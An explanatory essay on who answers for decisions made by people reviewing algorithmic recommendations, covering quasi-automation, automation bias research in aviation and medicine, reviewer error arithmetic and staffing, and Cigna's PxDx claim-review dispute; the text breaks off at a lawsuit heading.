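# Organisational responsibility for how people make decisions with algorithms

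## What an organisation decides when it puts a person beside an algorithm

Many organisations now use algorithms to recommend decisions about people, while an employee formally makes each decision. Hospitals do this for diagnoses, lenders for credit applications and welfare agencies for claims. An organisation that adopts such a tool also decides how long the employee has for each case, how much of the case she can examine, and what she is rewarded for. Researchers in psychology, engineering, moral philosophy and law study how these conditions change what people decide, and who answers for a decision that harms someone. They often use the same words in different senses, especially "responsible".

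### An invented insurer

A hypothetical health insurer in the United States, like many real ones, requires doctors to get its approval before certain treatments, a procedure known as prior authorisation. It has bought a model that compares each request with the insurer's coverage rules. If the model recommends approval, the software approves the request immediately. If the model recommends refusal, the request goes to a nurse, who can accept or override the recommendation.

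One morning the nurse receives a doctor's request for three weeks in a rehabilitation unit for a 68-year-old man who has had a stroke. The model recommends refusal because patients with similar scores usually recover at home. A physiotherapist has noted deep in the man's medical record that he lives alone and cannot yet stand up unaided, but the summary on the nurse's screen omits this. She follows the recommendation, and the man falls after he goes home.

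The company that built and sold the model is the developer (or "provider" in the EU's AI Act). The insurer, which uses the model and employs the nurse, is the deployer. The nurse is the reviewer, and the patient is the affected person.

Her manager sets the pace at fifteen cases an hour. Reading a summary and closing the case takes her three minutes, and reading the full record takes another twelve. Fifteen summaries take 45 minutes, which leaves her enough time to read one full record. She therefore decides on the summary alone for fourteen of every fifteen patients.

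Reviewability is what she can see, check and undo. Her screen shows the model's score, the half-page summary and a refusal letter ready to send, but the record is in another program. She can accept the model's result with one click, but overriding it requires written reasons and a supervisor's signature. She cannot recall the letter once it has been sent. The order in which she reads the material also matters. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a policy brief from Stanford University, warn that a machine-made summary can give a medical reviewer a preconceived notion of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that a professional assesses complex requests without such a summary.

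Head office also sets the nurse's incentives by appraising her on how many cases she closes and how often her decisions match the model's. Nobody counts the refusals that patients later overturn on appeal. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes this kind of bind as a goal conflict, in which a person must balance aims that are hard to reconcile, such as safety and cost, and notes that complex systems often fail at that point. It also observes that organisations choose the people in these roles, empower them or fail to, assign their workloads and help frame their decisions.

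Pace, reviewability and incentives make up the decision environment. Changing only one may achieve little. If the manager halved the hourly target but head office kept its appraisal formula, the nurse would have time to find the physiotherapist's note and would still lose marks for acting on it.

The law requires many American health plans to have a medical professional review every refusal, and KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* adds that many insurers pledged in 2025 to have professionals review refusals that involve clinical issues. Mello and colleagues report fears that these reviews are too shallow and that insurers press reviewers to follow the software, but they also say that concrete evidence on the tools' use and effectiveness is scarce. Insurers mostly report using AI to approve requests. Humphreys's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine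 Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), which covers 93 companies surveyed for state insurance regulators, recorded 52 that reported AI for approving prior authorisations in individual plans and 9 that reported it for denying them, though these counts may include planned and trial uses. The two uses probably differ less than the numbers suggest, because when software approves the easy requests, the reviewer knows that every request left in her queue is one it did not approve.

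### Automation, decision support and quasi-automation

If the insurer's software sent the refusal letters without human review, the decision would be fully automated. With the nurse in place, the insurer nominally has a decision-support system, in which software recommends or scores and a person formally decides. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that looks like decision support but works like full automation because the person does little more than rubber-stamp the output.

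One of Wagner's cases is the border officer who searches passengers that an algorithm has picked out from airline records. The officer can ignore the tip. But the EU's border agency estimates that officers have 12 seconds on average to judge a traveller, and police forces want every search carried out because they use the results to calibrate the algorithm. Wagner concludes that the algorithm in effect makes the decision while the officer is liable for it. His evidence that officers almost never ignore a tip is thin, since it rests on conversations with informed people, but his reasoning about the time pressure and the purpose of the searches does not depend on it.

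He proposes seven criteria for telling quasi-automation from real human decision-making. Four are about whether the person has enough time for the task, the right qualifications, access to all relevant information, and support, including psychological support where the material is disturbing. A fifth is whether the system serves the person or the person must adapt to it. The nurse is qualified, but she lacks time, and the information she needs is available only in another program.

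The other two criteria need more care. Wagner treats heavy personal liability as a sign that the organisation has put someone there to take the blame. Surgeons also carry heavy liability, but they do more than approve other people's decisions, so liability is a sign only when the person has little power. Wagner also holds that reviewers should have the authority to change decisions and should use it regularly. A low override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject) is equally consistent with a powerless reviewer and an accurate model. To tell which it is, the insurer would have to re-examine a sample of the refusals that reviewers accepted, using the full record.

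The label matters in practice because some legal protections apply only to decisions made without human involvement, and a deployer may escape them by adding a person. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, recommends a "presumption of automation by default". Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it operated autonomously and arrange oversight to match. The document gives advice on design and does not interpret the law. Even so, an insurer that followed it would no longer be able to cite the nurse's presence as its safeguard.

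### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues define a "human in the loop" as an individual involved in a particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm, and they deliberately don't require that the individual be effective. Their list of nine roles that such a person may fill was written for lawmakers, but it fits employers as well. The table applies the list to the nurse. Its last column follows their account of the roles of correcting errors, giving reasons and absorbing liability, and extends the same reasoning to the other roles.

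| Role | What the nurse would do | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch wrong refusals, adjust for unusual patients, notice bias against a group | The full record, time, power to change the result; for bias, figures across many cases |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Practice in deciding unaided, authority to halt it |
| Justificatory | Give the patient reasons | Insight into why the model recommended refusal |
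| Dignitary | Treat the patient as a person rather than a data record | Time to consider him individually |
| Accountability | Answer for the refusal | Power, information, judgement and time, if the blame is to be fair; her mere presence, if she is only to absorb liability |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that the insurer has done something about the risk | Nothing |
| Friction | Slow the flow of refusals | A pace well below the software's |
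| "Warm body" | Keep a nursing job in existence | A post |
| Interface | Carry information between patients, doctors and the software | Access to both sides |

One person can fill several roles, and the roles can conflict. An insurer that wanted its reviewer to slow decisions down would not set an hourly target. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in these posts are stand-ins, and they note that employees and professions often defend jobs by arguing that people catch errors. The work an organisation lets its reviewers do is therefore better evidence of their role than their job descriptions. The invented insurer would describe its nurse as a check on mistakes, but it has equipped her mainly to sign letters.

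Real reviewers sometimes correct errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that could flag people for benefit fraud, charge them and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report a later audit that found 93 per cent of the fully automated findings wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. Reviewers may not account for the whole gap, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even if they do, the agency wrongly accused more than two in five of the people whose cases a person had reviewed.

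### The MABA-MABA trap

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published lists of what people do better and what machines do better. Engineers came to call them MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Such lists invite the assumption that a person working with a machine will supply the strengths of both, a mistake that Crootof and colleagues call "the MABA-MABA trap". The insurer would make this mistake if it assumed that, because the model is fast and consistent and the nurse understands context, the pair will be fast, consistent and alert to context.

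The reasoning fails because the nurse and the model each change how the other works. The model's speed fills the nurse's queue, leaving her without the time she needs to understand context. How much context she sees also depends on the model's summary. After a year of accepting summaries, she may be worse at reading records, an effect researchers call skill fade. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it, also weakens her review. The job itself is puzzling too, because the insurer asks her to catch the mistakes of a system it bought to improve on human judgement.

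Telling people to distrust the machine does not remove the danger. The captain of the American destroyer USS John McCain had learned that his ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so he ran it in manual mode. As Crootof and colleagues recount, he did not know that manual mode switched off safeguards and let steering control pass between stations unnoticed. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. In August 2017 the ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died.

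Combining a person with an algorithm can work. For some years, teams of a human and a chess program beat both humans and programs playing alone. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate three levels of success, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, well enough that the pair outperforms either one alone. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and say it requires, among other things, time, resources and clear responsibilities. The insurer has assumed synergy without providing the resources for error detection.

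### Five senses of "responsible"

After the patient's fall, his family asks who was responsible. The question has at least five meanings, and the answers differ. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and sets conditions for each meaning.

Causing an outcome is the least demanding form of responsibility. Porter and colleagues count anything as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. The nurse's click and the manager's target, which left no time for the record, were both causes. The insurer's decision to show her a summary and the developer's software that left out the note were causes too. The model is also a cause, though on their account an AI system can have neither legal nor moral duties. Being a cause does not make anyone guilty.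 They criticise advice to English health service investigators to avoid the word "cause" in case it implies blame, because nobody can prevent the next accident without knowing what caused the last one.

A role is a set of tasks or duties attached to a position. The nurse must review refusals, the manager must set workable targets, the insurer must decide claims properly under its policies, and the developer must build a sound product and describe its limits. Porter and colleagues add that a role is fair only if it is clearly defined, suited to its context, feasible in practice and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. The nurse's role is not feasible, because she cannot examine fifteen records in an hour, and it conflicts with her other duties, because careful review lowers her appraisal.

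Legal liability depends on the jurisdiction and the type of claim. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm caused by the breach. The nurse and the manager could each face such a claim in principle. The insurer could be liable for its own negligence or for breach of its contract with the patient. It could also be vicariously liable, meaning that an employer pays for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The developer might face a claim over a defective product, or a claim from the insurer under their contract. A blameless party can therefore be liable while a blameworthy one is not.

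Owing an explanation is a separate matter. According to Porter and colleagues, people must answer for an outcome when they helped to cause it, acted voluntarily and without undue pressure, and could have foreseen it. The nurse can explain what she saw on the screen and why she clicked, but she cannot justify the hourly target or the appraisal formula. Her manager must justify the target, and the insurer must justify the formula. Only the developer can explain why the summary left out the physiotherapist's note. If the insurer answers the family's questions with "the system recommended it", it comes close to what Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call agency laundering, which means using a technology in a decision and letting it forestall demands for an explanation.

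A party deserves moral blame only if it meets the conditions for owing an explanation and also fell short of a duty or a standard of care that others could reasonably expect. The nurse deserves little blame for missing a note she had no time to find, but she would deserve a good deal if she had read it and clicked anyway. The manager's share depends on whether he chose the target or protested against it. The developer is to blame if it knew that its summaries omitted such notes and didn't disclose it. The insurer's share depends largely on whether it had seen its refusals overturned on appeal and left the conditions unchanged, although philosophers dispute whether an organisation can deserve blame beyond that of the people in it. Blaming the insurer does not by itself excuse the nurse, because the shares need not add up to a fixed total. In practice, the blame often falls on the person nearest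 the decision, whom Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", and in this case only the nurse's name is on the refusal letter.

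## Automation bias and what makes it stronger or weaker

Suppose the insurer's nurse had the full record open beside the summary, with time to read both, and confirmed the refusal anyway because the model had recommended it. Psychologists would call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output, or to stop looking for contrary evidence, because a machine produced it. People who show this bias may act on a wrong output, as the nurse does here (an error of commission), or miss something because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). The nurse would make an error of omission by leaving an emergency until the afternoon because the software had not marked it as urgent.

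Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) further distinguish weak from strong automation bias in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*. In the weak form, a person follows the system without looking at contrary evidence that she could easily have consulted. In the strong form, she follows it despite having looked at that evidence. The two need different remedies, since putting the record on the nurse's screen should help if she never opens it, but will do little if she reads the physiotherapist's note and still trusts the model more.

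They also exclude mistakes that result from an unreasonable workload. They count an error as automation bias only if there was contrary evidence that the person could have used. The nurse with fifteen cases an hour therefore shows no automation bias in the fourteen whose records she has no time to open. If her employer sent her on a course about trusting machines too much, it would be treating a problem caused by its staffing decision as a flaw in her thinking.

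### Neighbouring terms

Complacency means watching a system too little because it usually works. It overlaps heavily with weak automation bias. Justified trust means relying on a system in proportion to how reliable it is. If a system is right in 99 cases out of 100 and a reviewer has no better source to check it against, the reviewer isn't biased for following it, even in the case it gets wrong. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for the opposite of automation bias, when some people see an algorithm make a mistake and then reject its advice even where it does better than they do.

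Selective adherence means following advice when it matches what one already expects. The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one's job?* mentions it among the patterns that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied in public administration. Managers would find it hard to spot from overall figures. A nurse who believed that patients from one district exaggerate their needs could confirm the algorithm's refusals for those patients and overturn its refusals for others, and her override rate would still look normal.

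### From cockpits to mammograms

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate work because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not automate. One of those tasks is watching for failures in the automation. People are poor at watching for rare events, and operators lose skills they no longer practise, which makes them less able to take over when the system breaks down.

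In a 1992 simulation that Jovchevski and colleagues recount, Kathleen Mosier's team of aviation psychologists had pilots respond to an engine fire. Some pilots used an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the healthy engine. Three-quarters of them did, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether people who watch dials for a long time miss things with or without a machine's help. In a simulated flying task, 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters warned those students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map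 were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Despite these errors, they did better than the unaided students across all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

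These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was about 94. Their errors therefore seem to come more from saving effort than from blind trust. This fits Mosier and Skitka's explanation of automation bias, that people use the machine's output as a shortcut instead of searching for information. Other researchers put more weight on excessive trust. Skitka's data give them some support, because students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors.

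*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten supplied ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

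| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced readers were more than a third less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. That gap combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI system was simulated, and warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The system's error rate of 12 in 40 is also far higher than a hospital would knowingly accept.

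### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, supplied the missing comparison with unaided reading. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marked and scored suspicious regions. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the tool missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms. For the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they detected) fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the tool.

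The readers improved on the tool's false alarms, correctly clearing 39 per cent of these healthy cases with the tool and 21 per cent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a radiology news site, describes one normal mammogram on which the tool marked three spots with low scores. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious region when they worked alone, and two did so with the tool. The readers may have taken a weak mark, or none, as reassurance, which would have helped them clear healthy women but also led them to miss cancers. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on the missed cancers, 0.44 a second against 0.47, but this change seems too small to account for the whole loss. The sample was small, and everyone read without the tool first.

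Language models add fluent reasons to their recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident prose makes automation bias more likely, but identifies no study that tested this directly. There is better evidence that doctors follow wrong advice from such models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to use ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

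Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with the unaltered set and 76.1 per cent with the flawed set. Three of the six recommendations in the flawed set were still sound, so the drop on the flawed cases alone was probably larger. Using the tool was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

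Other experiments find much less bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue images was above or below 25 per cent, and then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI only 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 are about 7 per cent of all assessments, but that percentage isn't comparable with the mammography figures, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right. Answering before they saw the AI's estimate may have protected the experts from bias.

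*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of nine readers and 20 brain scans, examined false alarms. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3 per cent of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3 per cent without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable with or without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that more advanced trainees were much less susceptible to automation bias. But experience does not reliably protect people from it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier's team in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

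The task and setting also affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without bias used specialists doing tasks from their own work. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the mammography readers were specialists at a familiar task and still showed bias, although no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

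Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a 2026 trial in which some doctors had a chatbot's help with their consultations and others did not. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the doctors' clinical notes, and it did little better than chance. Wholesale copying would probably have left traces the classifier could detect. But the researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's assessments, so the trial does not show what the doctors would have done with a wrong one.

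### Catching errors and creating them

These experiments mostly count the wrong outputs that people accept, but an organisation also needs to count the correct outputs that they overturn. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, and a reviewer checks every case. She catches 40 per cent of the errors, correcting 20 and leaving 30. She also wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, which creates 19 new errors. Her review reduces the total number of errors only from 50 to 49.

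Engineers call the 40 per cent her detection rate and the 2 per cent her false-alarm rate. If the system makes E errors in N cases, and the reviewer has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the number of errors after review is:

E(1 − d) + (N − E)f

Review lowers the number of errors only if d/f is greater than (N − E)/E, the ratio of correct to wrong outputs. In the example, d/f is 20 and that ratio is 19, so review lowers the number of errors only slightly. The table shows the effect of changing one feature of the example at a time.

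| Situation, per 1,000 cases | System's errors | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| A more accurate system, same reviewer | 20 | 8 | about 20 | about 32 |
| Only difficult cases, same reviewer | 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 |
| A more suspicious reviewer (catches 60%, wrongly overturns 4%) | 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| A better-informed reviewer (catches 60%, wrongly overturns 2%) | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |

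If the system is more accurate and makes only 20 errors in 1,000 cases, the same reviewer does more harm than good. The organisation would get better results by accepting every output, even if the rarity of errors didn't affect her attention. Warning her to distrust the system may also backfire, because it can make her object more readily without making her better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. She then catches more errors but also creates more. Better information, such as the physiotherapist's note, helps her tell right outputs from wrong ones.

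The arithmetic assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that a reviewer who spots a wrong output replaces it with the right answer. If a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless second scan, a suspicious reader may prevent more harm than her false alarms cause. A reviewer may also have other purposes, such as giving the patient reasons. Still, nearly half of the overrides in the original example are mistakes, and a manager could not tell this from the 3.9 per cent override rate alone.

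Following the system is sometimes better in practice too. Skitka's students did better overall with their imperfect aid. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved diagnoses and wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. The net effect therefore depends on how often the advice is right. Doctors can also lose accuracy by using too little of a model's advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In breast imaging, RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports that 12 radiologists reading 150 examinations detected cancer more accurately with AI support and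 spent more time looking at real lesions.

A policy of accepting a system's output makes sense only for the kinds of case in which the organisation has measured the system's accuracy. A model that is right for 98 per cent of all stroke patients may be wrong much more often about those who live alone. If the insurer knew that, it could send those cases to its nurse and accept the model's output on the others.

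### What changes the bias

Training and warnings have had mixed results. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the same flying task, alone or in pairs. Some were told they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. Another group was taught about automation bias, including both kinds of error and how to prevent them. Students taught about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told they must check and 3.84 for those with ordinary training. But the students taught about the bias missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Neither the order to check nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction had a reliable effect.

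Adding a second person did not help either, but the experimenters had given the co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to work on. This is weak evidence about how an undistracted colleague would perform, but it gives employers reason to doubt that a second reviewer with a full workload would help. Even after 20 hours of training, doctors in Pakistan remained susceptible to planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the errors' effect.

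Seeing a model's reasons can help reviewers spot bad ones, but it can also make them rely on the model too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments with both results. Where explanations reduced over-reliance, they did so by making the output easy to check compared with doing the task alone. The nurse could check an explanation that said "no documented need for supervised care, see page 41", but a list of the factors that had influenced the score would give her nothing to compare with the record. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Pesapane similarly complains that the coloured maps highlighting parts of a scan show where the software found something but not why, and that they can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

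Showing uncertainty case by case has better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One randomly assigned group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a red, amber or green light with a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). It saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one worked. The lights would also mislead wherever the other models shared the first model's mistake.

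Another method is to make people decide before they see the output. *Trusting the Tool* classes this as a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes people think when they might otherwise accept the output, and reports that such steps reduce over-reliance. Pesapane gives trainee radiologists the same advice and calls it the cheapest protection. It needs little equipment but takes time, since the reviewer must do the whole task herself and then compare. It also doesn't remove the bias, since the pathology experts still gave up 38 right answers after deciding for themselves.

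Automation bias also tends to be stronger when disagreeing takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. People with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions. The insurer's override procedure likewise makes disagreeing more work for its nurse than agreeing.

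### Holding people to account

If people follow machines to save effort, those who expect to justify their decisions should check more. In "Accountability and Automation Bias" (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they knew they would be held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. "Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance" found a similar effect among 52 students who identified friends and enemies in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

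Professional pilots responded differently. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found no significant effect from varying how far pilots in automated cockpits had to account for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whichever condition they were in. Perhaps pilots already carry so much responsibility that an experimenter can add little. The researchers noticed the link with felt accountability only afterwards and did not produce it through the experiment, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

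The same pilots often "remembered" seeing expected cues that had not appeared. A reviewer who is asked months later what was on her screen may therefore give an honest but wrong answer, so her employer would do better to store what the software displayed.

These experiments do not support every kind of accountability. Making reviewers answer for the accuracy of their decisions gives them a reason to look for errors, but making them explain every departure from the model gives them a reason to agree with it. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Rewarding agreement would also discourage overrides.

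### Who controls these conditions

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, divide the causes of automation bias into design features, which the developer controls, and individual, motivational and organisational factors. Under the EU's AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name, developers are meant to help overseers stay aware of it. But awareness is only a small part of what the experiments varied, and in Skitka's experiment it did not reduce errors of omission. The table applies the evidence to a reviewer such as the nurse.

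| Condition | What the reviewer controls | What an organisation controls |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Whether she forms a view before looking, if the output is not already on her screen | The deployer sets the order of work and the time for it; the developer decides whether the software can hide the output |
| Checking the evidence | Whether she uses the access and time she has | The deployer sets both |
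| Explanations and uncertainty | Whether she treats them as a reason to look again | The developer builds them; the deployer chooses which product to buy |
| Training | Her attention and effort | The deployer sets the content, hours and practice cases |
| Accountability | Her own standards | The deployer decides what she must answer for |
| Disagreeing | Whether she speaks up | The deployer sets the steps, signatures and consequences |
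| Choice of cases | Usually nothing | The deployer decides which outputs get a review |

The reviewer keeps some responsibility in nearly every row. A nurse who has time, access and authority but never opens a record is careless, however her employer has set up the screen. But most of what she controls depends on what someone else chose earlier. She cannot form an independent view if the software shows its answer first, and a long override form makes that answer harder to reject, however conscientious she is.

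The deployer is also best placed to find out whether its reviewers have the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the bias is difficult to prove in a particular case, partly because nobody may know what the right decision was. Experimenters avoid that difficulty by planting errors in cases where they know the right answer. An insurer could do the same with old requests that independent doctors had already examined, mixing them into the nurse's queue and stopping any letters before they went out. If she caught the planted errors with the full record but missed them with the summary, the insurer would know to change the screen before retraining her.

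## Review capacity: time, volume and attention

Showing a nurse the full record helps only if she has time to read it. Review capacity is the number of cases that the available staff can examine properly in the time they have. An organisation can estimate how much review capacity a new system will require before buying it, because the estimate needs only three numbers.

### How many reviewers a queue needs

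For any period, such as an hour or a month:

reviewers needed = (cases × minutes per case) ÷ (minutes each reviewer has for review)

If the invented insurer's nurse read the full record for every case, each hour's fifteen cases would take her 225 minutes. The insurer would need 3.75 nurses to keep up, and it has one. It would need more to cover time spent on phone calls, training and breaks.

Even then the result is a minimum, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer handles cases that arrive at random and vary in length. If the work fills a share ρ of her time, the average case waits ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average handling time before she opens it. With fifteen-minute cases, the wait is an hour when ρ is 80 per cent and nearly five hours when it is 95 per cent. At 100 per cent the backlog grows without limit. A manager who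 staffs exactly to the formula will soon face a backlog, and the quickest way to clear it is to allow fewer minutes per case.

### Cigna's PxDx

The best-documented dispute about how long reviewers spend on each case concerns Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In March 2023 ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum based on internal records and interviews with former staff. It describes a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which checks whether the treatment on a bill matches a diagnosis for which Cigna considers it necessary. If it doesn't, the bill goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said that these doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that fifty took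 ten seconds.

According to the records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The table shows what other average review times would have required. It assumes that a full-time doctor spends all 320 working hours in two months (40 eight-hour days) on review.

| Time per refusal | Total review time for 300,000 refusals | Full-time doctors needed |
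|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | Less than one |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | About 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | About 78 |
| 15 minutes | 75,000 hours | About 234 |

Five minutes is an assumed time for opening a file and looking for a reason to pay. At that pace, Cigna would have needed about 104 doctors if each had six hours a day for review instead of eight.

Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is wrong. The number of refusals per doctor gives a separate upper limit on the average time spent on each claim. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the two months, according to a spreadsheet that former Cigna doctors explained to the reporters. If she had spent all 320 hours on them, she would have averaged less than ten seconds on each. Cigna did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about these numbers.

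Reviews were this fast because proper review was expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it cost less to pay for cheap tests than to refuse them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. At a few hundred dollars each, proper reviews would have cost more than the refusals saved, so the saving depended on skipping them. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

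In its public reply, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna calls PxDx a simple process for paying doctors faster. The company says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks. It says the check denies nobody care because it happens after treatment, and that the doctor can appeal or resubmit the claim with a corrected code. Cigna says the software only matches codes and involves no algorithm, and that medical directors review the mismatches. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

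Wrongly refusing a $350 blood test does less harm than wrongly refusing a stay in a rehabilitation unit, and software can compare two codes without a doctor's help. But if the doctor sees only the codes the software has already compared, her signature adds no information. She could correct a mistake only if she knew something about the patient that the codes leave out.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

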